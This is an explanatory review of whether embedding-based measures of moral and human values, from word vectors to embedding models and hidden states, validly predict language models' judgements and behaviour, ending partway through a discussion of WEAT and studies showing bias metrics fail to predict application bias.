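# Embedding-Based Measures of Values in Language Models: Do They Predict Behaviour?

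## What an embedding-based measure of values is, and what predictive validity requires

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar numbers, so researchers can treat each text as a point in a space, where closer points have closer meanings. An embedding-based measure of values finds the direction in that space from descriptions of wrongdoing to descriptions of good deeds, then scores a new sentence by how far along that direction it lies. The approach grew out of work on bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that gender bias in word embeddings has a direction that can be subtracted out, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) extends this line of work to sets of moral directions inside language models.

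A researcher studying how GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's closed models, represents moral goodness can ask it to rate deeds, but cannot see the numbers it computes to produce its answers. She can also buy access to OpenAI's embedding models, which are networks that take in a text and return one vector instead of a continuation. In *Value Entanglement*, a study of how models tell moral goodness from other kinds of goodness, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used embedding models from OpenAI and Google as a "proxy" for the closed GPT and Gemini models. They warned that the vectors may not match any layer of a generating model, meaning the language model whose outputs and values are being studied, but used them as the closest approximation available. Anthropic offers no embedding model of its own, according to its developer page *Embeddings*, so researchers have no equivalent proxy for Claude.

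The two questions about a score of this kind are whether it reflects the internal states that drive the generating model's outputs and whether it predicts that model's statements and actions.

### Three things called embeddings

The oldest of the three is the fixed word vector. An algorithm tracks which words appear near each other in a very large body of text and adjusts a vector for each word until words that occur together lie close together. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, used GloVe, a well-known set of such vectors that gives each word 300 numbers learned from about 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The result is a lookup table with one vector per word, so "good" has the same vector whether it describes a deed, a meal or a sentence. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, calls this blending of senses the core limitation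 of fixed vectors. He also finds them unusually usable as instruments, because anyone can list a vector's nearest neighbours to see what it stands for, and punctuation and capital letters hardly affect it.

An embedding model produces the second kind, a single vector for a whole text. OpenAI's guide *Vector embeddings* gives the default length for text-embedding-3-large as 3072 numbers, whether the input is one adjective or several pages. Companies sell these vectors for tasks such as search, clustering and recommendation, and the intended task can affect the vector. Google's guide *Embeddings* strongly recommends that developers include the task in the text they submit to gemini-embedding-2, so the same sentence will generally get different vectors when prepared for classification and for similarity judgements. An embedding model and a language model from the same company may also have been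 trained on information from different periods. OpenAI states that its current embedding models lack information about events after September 2021, while the GPT-5.4 versions that Cho and colleagues questioned are dated March 2026.

Hidden states, also called residual stream activations, are the vectors that a generating model holds for each token at each layer. The model splits its input into tokens, looks up a starting vector for each in a table, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute new ones, so a hidden state depends on context. The word "good" has the same starting vector in "a good deed" and "a grammatically good sentence", but the two uses end up with different hidden states. From the last layer's vector at the end of the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and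 repeats the process. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model of 28 layers has 560 hidden states, where an embedding model would return one vector. Researchers therefore have to choose which hidden states to use, and Plisiecki regards the choice of layer as an open problem for measurement because the layers mix spelling, syntax and meaning in different proportions.

Of these three, only the hidden states help produce the generating model's output. Deleting OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large would not change how GPT-5.4 answers moral questions, unless an answer drew on a document search that used the embedding model. An embedding model also has hidden states, but they produce only its embedding vector.

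The vectors can still be a useful measure without causing the model's behaviour, just as a barometer helps forecast rain without causing it. A barometer works because air pressure is related to the weather. A proxy embedding needs a comparable relationship to the generating model, such as similar training text or a similar network, and the strength of that relationship has to be tested.

### Semantic projection, step by step

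A single distance between two word embeddings cannot show that the words are alike in one respect and different in another. Grand and colleagues give the example of dolphins and alligators, which are similar in size, though alligators are far more dangerous. Their method, semantic projection, compares words along one direction in the embedding space, such as the one for size, and ignores the others.

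The researcher first chooses examples of each end of the scale. For size, Grand and colleagues took "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They drew all nine differences between a word from the first group and a word from the second, and averaged them, which comes to the same thing as subtracting one group's average from the other's:

v = (average of the positive vectors) − (average of the negative vectors)

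Several words are better than one pair because any single pair is a rough guide. In the GloVe space, the line between two antonyms was on average nearly 60 degrees from the average of the other eight lines for the same feature. That is still much closer than lines for different features, which were almost perpendicular.

When the scale is a value, v is a value direction. For moral goodness in the embedding models, Cho and colleagues subtracted a set of phrases including "morally wrong", "unethical" and "truly nefarious" from a set including "morally virtuous", "ethical" and "very conscientious". For open models, whose hidden states they could read, they built the direction from 48 sentences about good deeds, such as smuggling clean water into a war zone on foot, and 48 about bad deeds, such as setting off a nuclear device to trigger a tsunami.

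The last step is to score an item x, and here there are two common formulas:

inner-product score = x·v / |v|

cosine score = x·v / (|x| |v|)

The vertical bars mean a vector's length, and x·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The inner-product score is how far x extends along the direction v. The cosine score divides this by the length of x, so it depends only on the angle between x and v.

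The inner product and the cosine can rank the same two items differently. Suppose v = (1, 0), A = (3, 4) and B = (2, 0.5). The inner product with v is 3 for A and 2 for B, so it ranks A first. The cosine divides these values by the items' lengths, 5 for A and about 2.06 for B, which gives 0.60 and 0.97 and ranks B first. Which ranking is right depends on what length represents. If a longer vector indicates stronger moral content, the cosine discards relevant information, but it is the safer measure if length reflects something irrelevant, such as how common a word is.

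The cosine has its own weakness, because it depends on where the origin lies. Subtracting 4 from the second coordinate of both items gives A = (3, 0) and B = (2, −3.5). The inner products are still 3 and 2, but the cosines are now 1.00 and 0.50, so A now scores higher than B even though the two items have not moved relative to each other. This matters in practice because vectors from language models often cluster in one part of the space. Plisiecki lists this clustering, called anisotropy, among the reasons why cosines there may be poor guides to meaning.

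The choice of formula does not affect the ranking with OpenAI's embeddings, because OpenAI scales every vector to length 1. It can affect the ranking with GloVe vectors and hidden states. Cho and colleagues scored embeddings by cosine and hidden states by inner product, so their two kinds of score differ in formula, example material and the network that produced the vectors.

Either formula will return a number for any text and any direction, so even a word with no moral content, such as "Tuesday", has a position on the moral scale. Getting a number therefore doesn't show that it measures anything, and psychologists have been arguing for seventy years about how to establish whether a score does.

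### What makes a score valid

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe an employer who tests job applicants by having them manipulate blocks. The employer wants to predict how well they will do the job, so job performance is the criterion, the outcome used to check the test's predictions. The test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with job performance recorded later. If the criterion is measured at the same time as the test, the correlation shows concurrent validity, which people usually study when they want to substitute one test for another. An embedding score used in place of a reading of hidden states is such a substitute.

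A score has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts a criterion that was not used to build it. For a language model whose weights do not change, this independence matters more than whether the score was measured before the criterion.

Validating a test is harder in most of psychology than in hiring, because there is often no single outcome that defines the attribute being measured. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. Cronbach and Meehl call the question of whether a test measures the underlying attribute construct validity, and they answer it by accumulating evidence. In the example, X also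 correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. This rules out the ambition explanation, which would have predicted a different pattern.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two kinds of validity. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same attribute, preferably ones that use very different methods. Discriminant validity is lack of agreement with measures of different attributes. Its absence can invalidate a test, because a score that rises with everything doesn't measure any particular attribute. A moral direction should sort actions by their morality, regardless of the grammar of the sentences describing them. If grammar affects the sorting, the model or the measure shows what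 Cho and colleagues call value entanglement, a conflation of different kinds of good.

Two measures can also correlate highly because they share an instrument. Campbell and Fiske reprint scores for schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as scored by a word-association test. The ratings evidently owed much to the rating procedure or to a general liking for the child. Two directions in one embedding space also share an instrument, so a correlation between them needs checking by another method before anyone attributes it to the model that generated the text.

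Accurate prediction does not by itself make a good instrument. OpenAI describes a program that learns to predict a food reviewer's star rating out of five from the review's embedding alone, with an average error of 0.39 stars. The program can use any combination of the embedding's numbers that works, including numbers that relate to the product rather than the reviewer's opinion of it. Plisiecki examines this difference between useful features and interpretable scales. In semantic projection, the researcher fixes the direction before looking at the criterion, so a successful prediction is better evidence that the instrument is good.

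An intrinsic measure uses a model's representations, while an extrinsic measure uses its performance in a task. A projection of the generating model's hidden states is an intrinsic measure of that model. A projection of vectors from text-embedding-3-large is an intrinsic measure of text-embedding-3-large, not of the generating model.

### Three criteria that are easy to confuse

"The measure is valid" can mean at least three things, depending on the criterion.

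Human ratings are the most common criterion. Grand and colleagues had 25 people place each item on a sliding scale and compared the results with their projections. Cho and colleagues collected about 41 human ratings for each of 68 sentences, on a scale from −10 (morally wrong) to +10 (morally virtuous). Agreement with such ratings shows that the vectors contain information about what people consider good, but it doesn't directly show anything about a model that generates text. It can also mislead, because if a model's values differed from ours, an accurate measure would have to disagree with human ratings wherever the values differed, and anyone worried about the model wants to know about those differences.

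An embedding score can also be tested against hidden states, by checking whether a sentence's score matches its position inside the model that generated it. This comparison is possible only for models with open weights. A match would justify calling the embedding a proxy, but it would not show that the model uses the direction in question when it answers. Researchers test that by intervening, for instance with directional ablation, which removes a direction from the hidden states while the model runs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projects hidden states onto moral axes and then steers the model along them to see whether its outputs shift. According to the paper, most evaluations of model morality have looked only at output text.

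The third criterion is behaviour, which is that text or anything else the model does. A behavioural measure is any score computed from outputs, which may be ratings, choices between options, free text, or the steps an agent takes with real tools. *Value Entanglement* uses ratings. Each model scored random batches of ten sentences over a hundred rounds, on the same −10 to +10 scale the human participants used.

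Behaviour may be the final criterion for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. They imagine checking a drawing test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. The drawing may be as good a sample of rigidity as the straightening of the blotter. A model's rating of one sentence under one prompt is also a small sample of its behaviour. People can also come to trust a test more than the criterion they first checked it against. They first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and later trusted it over touch because it proved more regular and theory explained why. A measure of hidden states might one day be trusted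 over a model's own answers in the same way, though it would need a similar record of rough agreement, greater regularity and a theory that explains it.

### Recognising the good and being moved by it

"Value representation" can mean two things, whichever formula is used to measure it. Cho and colleagues use it to mean representing a quantity, namely how good a statement is along some dimension of value, much as one might represent the typical size of an animal. By this definition, a model represents moral value if it can place deeds correctly on the scale. A swindler can do this too, since he needs to know what an honest person would do in order to imitate one, but his knowledge of honesty will not predict how he treats a customer. In the second sense, having a value means that it affects what one chooses, especially when something else favours a different choice.

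A language model has to continue texts such as sermons, court reports and crime novels, and it would do this badly if it couldn't tell cruelty from kindness. We should therefore expect a clear moral direction in its hidden states, or in an embedding model's vectors, whether or not the model acts well.

The distinction between recognising values and acting on them also applies to the behavioural criterion, because some outputs display only recognition. An example is a model's rating of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" near the top of a scale. An embedding score that predicted such ratings perfectly would have predictive validity for moral judgements on request. We would need a separate test to find out whether it also predicted what the same model does as an agent with a deadline and a chance to cheat, and that test would have to use this conduct as the criterion.

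The disagreement over embedding-based measures is largely about how much can be inferred from embeddings about the model that generates the answers and about its behaviour. One view is that embeddings reveal how models represent value, because all these networks train on language with a common moral structure, which projection recovers. A second is that the scores fail where it matters, because a position in a vector space does not predict what a model does. A third is that values have to be measured in the hidden states that produce the generating model's answers, with interventions to confirm that they do. These views differ on three questions. The first is whether an embedding model arranges texts as the generating model does, which researchers can test by correlating the two spaces' tables of pairwise similarities (representational similarity analysis). The second is whether embeddings,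 hidden states and behaviour agree when all three are measured on the same sentences. The third is what agreement or disagreement between such measures would prove.

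## The view that embeddings reveal how models represent value

People often pass judgement when they write, as when they praise rescuers, complain about hotels or apologise for lies. A network that learns from billions of such sentences represents each text with only a few thousand numbers, so it has to store patterns of praise and blame compactly. Supporters of embedding-based measures think this produces a direction from bad to good, and that projecting a sentence onto this direction recovers the evaluation that people put into the training text.

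They also think that projection measures values more cleanly than questioning does. A chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and partly on chance. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, prefer embeddings because they avoid elaborate prompts, random variation between answers and special rules for extracting a rating from token probabilities. Answers also reflect post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to respond in ways that people approve of. According to Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, many alignment methods seem to make openly problematic outputs rarer but leave internal biases that resurface later. Embedding models are not trained to be tactful, so their vectors might preserve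 evaluations that post-training hides in a chatbot's answers.

### From word vectors to a moral direction

The early evidence concerned ordinary facts more than values. Grand, Blank and colleagues ran 52 experiments with GloVe vectors for *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), the journal version of their 2018 study. Each experiment paired a category, such as animals, sports or cities, with a feature, such as size, danger or cost, and compared the projections with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.47. In the median experiment, projections and people agreed on which of two items ranked higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the shortfall, because ratings from one half of the raters typically correlated 0.94 with ratings from the other half.

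Results varied widely around that median. Projection ordered first names by gender almost as people did (r = 0.94), but its ordering of cities by cost correlated slightly negatively with theirs (r = −0.15). A researcher can't tell from the projections alone whether they match people's judgments, so success with the sizes of animals doesn't guarantee success with moral goodness. The results also depend heavily on the subtraction that defines the direction. When Grand and colleagues projected items onto one end of a scale alone, the median correlation fell to 0.06. "Big" and "small" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors presumably have a lot in common, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

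Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, took the idea to morality and to BERT, a network that Google trained to fill in missing words. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find their direction. PCA treats a set of vectors as a cloud of points and looks for the line along which the cloud is most spread out:

first principal component = the direction w, of length 1, for which the variance of x·w is largest

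The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA needs no labels, but its results depend heavily on the choice of texts. Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", which earlier work had placed at various points between positive and negative, and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?". These actions differ mainly in how people judge them, so the first component is likely to run from wrong to right.

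Schramowski and colleagues found a clear single direction for right and wrong in BERT's sentence vectors. The first principal component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, which they concede might look low, but the other leading components had little to do with right and wrong. They could not find a clear single direction in the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from Google, where the first two components accounted for 12.11% and 7.86%. A network can evidently handle moral language without arranging it along one dominant direction.

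To compare BERT's scores with human judgments, the researchers asked 29 students yes-or-no questions about actions with and without context, such as "kill" and "kill time", and ran a second study with online workers. They report that the scores correlated strongly with the answers in both groups. They caution that the scores reflect the people who wrote the training text, mostly English speakers, and that they did not try to show that BERT understands morality.

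They also used BERT's moral direction to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, away from toxic continuations. This is the closest the early work came to a generating model's behaviour, but BERT's scores acted on GPT-2's text from outside the model, so the steering could work even if GPT-2 represented value differently from BERT.

### One direction for pleasantness

GloVe and BERT are far weaker than the networks that people now use. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, tested text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial embedding model that OpenAI built on GPT-3, on a benchmark of moral scenarios called ETHICS. For the benchmark's utilitarian part, crowdworkers ranked the short scenarios in about 23,000 pairs by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them. In one pair,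 someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums (from the team's earlier report, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023).

The researchers first embed every training scenario and rescale each coordinate to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then run PCA and keep only the first component, which reduces each scenario to a single number. To compare scenarios S and T, they subtract T's number from S's and fit a logistic regression that turns the difference into a probability that S is the more pleasant. The researchers use the human labels only in this last step, to determine which end of the component is the pleasant one and where to put the cut-off.

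This single number identified the right scenario in 73.9% of test pairs. BERT-large, fine-tuned on the whole labelled ETHICS training set, got 74.6%. Freire and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone gives a model some grasp of human wellbeing, and that one direction in its embeddings can serve as a utility function, a scale of how good situations are for people.

Human guidance helped determine the direction, even though the labels were used only at a late stage. As Freire and colleagues point out, the dataset is a form of supervision, because its makers built it to isolate differences in pleasantness. PCA on a random sample of web pages would probably find something else first, such as topic or style. The result still shows that pleasantness is a major source of variation among embeddings of sentences that differ in pleasantness, and a network with no information about pleasantness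 could not have produced that variation.

The embeddings also contained more information about wellbeing than a single direction captured. Accuracy rose to 81.84% with 300 components, and 10 to 50 were often enough for most of the gain. But a regression with 300 adjustable weights is very different from a fixed scale. It is more like the program that predicts star ratings from whichever numbers in the embedding improve its predictions.

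The researchers compared small and large models from four families. With 300 components, accuracy never fell as the models in a family got bigger, but with only one component it sometimes did, for instance in Microsoft's DeBERTa family. Larger models therefore had at least as much usable information about pleasantness, but a projection needs that information to lie along the main axis, and it did not reliably do so.

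The embedding results were also sensitive to prompt wording. When the team wrapped each scenario in a phrase such as "How pleasant is the following scenario?", their 2023 report found that the choice of phrase mattered a lot, and that wording that helped one model could hurt another. The same report gives 68.4% as the best one-component result for scenarios embedded singly, and 73.7% when PCA was applied to the differences between the two scenarios in a pair. The 2024 paper reports 73.9% for scenarios embedded singly with no added wording. The result for singly embedded scenarios therefore differs by more than five points between two reports on the same project, so it is sensitive to the details of the analysis.

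Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4 scored even higher on ETHICS, reaching 88% through careful prompting alone. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than text-embedding-ada-002, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The comparison is still evidence against assuming that an embedding will reveal knowledge that doesn't show in a model's answers.

### The circle of human values

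Pleasantness is a single scale, whereas people's values form a system in which some support each other and others conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes basic values as goals that guide people across situations, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are compatible, and people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict, so people's ratings of them correlate negatively. Schwartz and his colleagues have found this arrangement in questionnaire data from 49 countries.

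Their instrument, the Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire, consists of 57 short portraits, three for each of 19 values. One describes a person who finds it important to form views independently, and another describes a person who finds it important to have a good time. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them.

Pellert and colleagues tested whether embeddings of the 57 items could reproduce the circle without human ratings. Unprocessed embeddings could not, because almost no pairs of items were negatively related. The items all share the same form ("It is important to him..."), register and general subject, which pushes their vectors in the same direction.

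A made-up example with three coordinates shows the effect. Let the first coordinate stand for everything the items have in common:

conformity = (3, 1, 0), self-direction = (3, −1, 0), universalism = (3, 0, 1), power = (3, 0, −1)

The cosine between conformity and self-direction is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, although they are opposites. The cosine between conformity and universalism, which are unrelated in this example, is 0.9, so the opposites score only slightly lower than the unrelated pair. Subtracting the average of the four vectors, (3, 0, 0), from each leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The opposites then have a cosine of −1 and the unrelated pair has a cosine of 0.

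This subtraction is the central step of the method, which Pellert and colleagues call Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials, or SQuID. If y₁ to y₅₇ are the item embeddings, each item's differential is

dᵢ = yᵢ − (y₁ + y₂ + ... + y₅₇)/57

Earlier researchers had retrained embedding models to handle contradiction, or had stopped trying to predict the sign of the correlation. SQuID requires no retraining or human data and works with any embedding model. The next step is to average the three differentials for each value, which gives 19 vectors, and to correlate each of the 171 pairs of vectors across their coordinates.

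The main result compares these 171 correlations with the 171 correlations between the same values in human ratings. The two sets correlate at 0.74, and squaring this gives about 0.55, hence "55% of variance explained". Some pairs of values go together in people and others conflict, and a linear prediction from the embedding correlations accounts for 55% of this variation across pairs. The figure doesn't measure how well embeddings predict the values of any person or model.

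Subtracting an average guarantees some negative correlations whatever the items mean, because the adjusted vectors must add up to zero. The evidence is therefore where the negative correlations fall, and a correlation of 0.74 with human data means that they mostly fall where Schwartz's theory predicts. Pellert and colleagues also applied SQuID to three personality questionnaires and reported that the range of correlations widened, by an average of 262% for one of them. This is weaker evidence, because the subtraction automatically causes some widening, and a wider range does not show that the right items are negatively correlated.

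The uncertainty around 0.74 is probably larger than the reported interval of 0.66 to 0.80. The standard formula gives that interval for 171 independent observations, but these pairs are not independent because each of the 19 values appears in 18 of them. The 0.74 figure also comes from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of five embedding models.

Two other tests give results for all five. One uses Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items of a scale hang together. For k items,

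alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

This measure is 0 when the items are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. In human data, the variance is across respondents, so Pellert and colleagues treat each coordinate of the embedding as a respondent. For the other test, they draw a two-dimensional map with similar values close together, rotate it to fit the map from human data as closely as possible, and calculate a congruence coefficient for each axis. By convention, coefficients from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fair similarity.

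| Source of the data | Average alpha | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| gemini-embedding-exp-03-07 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| KaLM-embedding-multilingual-mini | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Human ratings | 0.70 | – | – |

Random vectors gave an average alpha of −0.05, so all five models captured something real. Only the best model matched human consistency, and it reached the conventional threshold for fair similarity only on its first axis. The worst match came from mpnet-personality, even though its developers had trained it specifically on personality items. Google's embedding model, the kind researchers use as a proxy for a closed language model, came second on the maps.

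Pellert and colleagues, who published the study in March 2026, acknowledge its limits. The questionnaire is freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data, perhaps along with articles that explain the theory. The researchers doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct. But training could still have made the embeddings of items printed side by side more similar. Testing the models on newly written items would settle the matter. The researchers also leave open whether the unexplained 45% comes from noise in the human ratings, biases in the training text or a real difference between what the two kinds of data measure.

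Even an embedding model that reproduced the circle perfectly would capture only how values relate to each other, not which values anyone holds. Two people can agree that power and universalism conflict while one prioritises power and the other universalism. The circle recurs across countries because it allows for people in them to have different priorities. A language model that generates text could likewise represent the same relations while favouring any of the values.

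### From human ratings to a model's values

All these tests compare embedding scores with human data: sliding-scale ratings, yes-or-no answers, rankings of toothbrushes, and questionnaires from 49 countries. None compares the scores with a generative model's hidden states or behaviour, so the tests show that embeddings encode human values, but not that any generative model uses that encoding.

Supporters can reply that the embedding model and the generating model learned from largely the same text. If human evaluations are prominent enough in that text to shape one model, they probably shaped the other too, and it would be odd for GPT to lack a distinction that OpenAI's embedding model draws easily. Cho and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they used embeddings in place of GPT's and Gemini's hidden states to compare moral with grammatical goodness. The reply would be stronger if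 large networks tend to converge on similar representations, as some researchers argue.

It is a reasonable argument for the claim that a generating model also represents human evaluations. A proxy needs more than that, because its scores have to match the generating model's item by item. Two measures can each resemble human judgements and still differ from each other. If measures A and B correlate a and b with the same human ratings, then the correlation between A and B must lie within the range

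ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When both correlate 0.74 with the ratings, their correlation with each other can be anything from about 0.10 to 1.

Wynn and colleagues had people rate the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver or asking a police officer for directions. Each pair received more than 20 ratings. They also computed the similarities from 16 embedding models and asked several GPT models to rate the pairs, then correlated each set with the human averages. The correlation was 0.308 for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 0.396 for GPT-4. By the formula above, the correlation between these two models could therefore be anywhere from −0.75 to almost 1. It would be about 0.12 if the models had nothing in common except their resemblance to people. They very likely share more than that,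 including quirks of web text that human raters lack, but their correlations with the human ratings don't show how much more.

Correlations around 0.3 are low for a method that supposedly recovers human evaluations. Part of the explanation is that the raters judged overall similarity, which mixes many features, just as an overall comparison of dolphins and alligators mixes size with danger. A model could match people poorly on this question and still order the actions well from wrong to right. The spread among the embedding models is harder to reconcile with the argument from shared text. Models tuned to recognise paraphrases scored highest, at 0.257 to 0.315, while those tuned to match questions with answers scored only 0.063 to 0.203. All of them learned from large amounts of ordinary human writing, so the task a model was tuned for seems to have changed its geometry considerably, and generating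 text is a different task from either of these.

The main experiment in the same study is more favourable to embeddings. Wynn and colleagues built a simple learning program that chose among ten actions at a time, received a reward close to the human morality score of its choice, and used one model's table of similarities to guess the value of actions it had not tried. It learned on 25 actions and then chose among the other 25. Across models, the more closely the similarities matched human ones, the higher the program's average reward on the new actions (a rank correlation of 0.63) and the fewer immoral choices it made (−0.69). It made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds when it used human similarities, compared with about 438 when it used similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. Embeddings with a human-like structure are therefore useful for teaching a system what people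 value. However, the program was a separate regression, so the experiment doesn't show what the language models themselves would choose.

When Wynn and colleagues let nine chat models make the choices directly, most averaged fewer than one immoral action, and the correlation between human-like similarities and reward shrank to 0.10. They attributed this to a ceiling effect, presumably caused by the models' training to conform to human preferences. A supporter of embeddings can take it as a reason to examine representations instead of behaviour, since a test that nearly every model passes cannot distinguish between them. But if post-training made these models choose well, it also helps determine their behaviour, and an embedding from a separate model does not reflect it. Anyone who claims that embeddings reveal a deployed chatbot's values has to assume that post-training changed its outward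 behaviour but left the values it acquired in pretraining mostly intact.

The argument from shared text also helps least where a model might differ from people. Suppose an embedding model scores lying to protect a friend much lower than human raters do. Human evaluations in the training text cannot explain the gap, because a network that had only absorbed them would have agreed with the raters. The gap might come from the embedding model's training task, its size or the phrases the researcher used to define the direction, and none of these is a reason to expect the same gap in GPT.

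## The view that embedding measures do not predict what models do

Sceptics about embedding-based measures would trust a geometric score only if it predicts what a model says or does. In a case like the protective lie, they would check whether GPT also judges such lies more harshly than people do. If it does, the score correctly predicted something about GPT, but if GPT judges them as people do, the score described only the embedding model.

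Researchers have tested measures of social bias against model behaviour for longer than measures of values, and the bias measures have often failed to predict it. A bias of this kind is an association and, unlike a value, doesn't rank anything as better or worse. "Engineer" may lie closer to "he" than to "she" simply because of the sentences in which people use these words. In both cases, though, researchers measure how close a text lies to two contrasting groups of words and infer how a system will behave. If that inference is unreliable for bias, supporters of value scores need a reason to think it is more reliable for values.

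A value score might predict a model's moral ratings better than a bias score predicts unfair treatment. In most tests of bias, the measured association is irrelevant to the task, so a system can do the task well and ignore it. Rating a deed's morality involves the same attribute that a moral direction in the embedding space is supposed to capture. This reasoning applies less to an agent's conduct, where moral considerations compete with the agent's other goals.

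### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common measure of bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer the strength of people's associations from how quickly they pair concepts, but used the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of reaction times.

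The researcher chooses two sets of target words, such as jobs that people stereotypically associate with men and jobs that they associate with women, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. Each target word t then gets an association score:

s(t) = (average cosine of t with the male words) − (average cosine of t with the female words)

The result of the test is an effect size, which compares the two sets of jobs:

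effect size = (average s of the first set − average s of the second set) / standard deviation of s over all the jobs

Here is a made-up example with two jobs in each set:

| Job | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| physician | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| secretary | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

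The averages for the two sets are 0.25 and −0.25, a difference of 0.50. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.255, so the effect size is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

WEAT is closely related to semantic projection. If every vector has length 1, s(t) equals the inner product of t with the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector. That difference is a direction from female to male, built in the same way as a direction from morally wrong to morally good. Evidence about whether WEAT predicts behaviour is therefore relevant to semantic projection too.

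The WEAT effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of jobs separate, not how strong the associations are. If all four association scores in the example were half as large, the standard deviation would also halve, and the effect size would still be 1.96. This is a weakness because a system's errors might well depend on the strength of the associations.

Caliskan and her colleagues used WEAT to show that embeddings reproduce associations found in people. Other researchers later used it to predict bias in systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) call this change of purpose "a somewhat muddy logical journey" in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether lowering bias in embeddings also lowers it in the applications that use them.

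### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

To run that check, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings that differed in bias. They trained word vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used two methods to decrease or increase the bias. The first method changed the training text. They removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a talented female housekeeper, to reduce bias, and removed sentences that went against a stereotype to increase it. The second method changed the trained vectors, moving some pairs of words closer together and others further apart.

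They used each set of vectors as the fixed input to a new system, trained the system for a task and measured how unequally it treated different groups. One task was coreference resolution, working out which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a system that associates farmers with men may wrongly link "she" to the nurse. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a biased detector might miss more of the abuse aimed at one group.

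They measured unfairness as a gap in precision or in recall. For hate speech, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the detector flags. A detector with lower recall for tweets about women lets more abuse of women through, while one with lower precision censors more harmless tweets about them.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested hundreds of trained models and plotted the results in 32 scatterplots, one for each combination of task, type of bias, embedding algorithm, WEAT word list and measure of unfairness. If WEAT were a dependable predictor, every plot would show a clear positive correlation, but they report that none does. They present the correlations in plots and verbal descriptions, without coefficients.

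WEAT came closest to predicting behaviour in coreference with word2vec, where it had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall. With fastText vectors, it had no significant correlation on the same task. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. In the case of recall, this was because the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers had moved the finished vectors and moderately negative when they had changed the training text, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation for bias against women under any condition. There was one for bias against migrants, but only under one narrow set of conditions, and the researchers thought it was probably noise.

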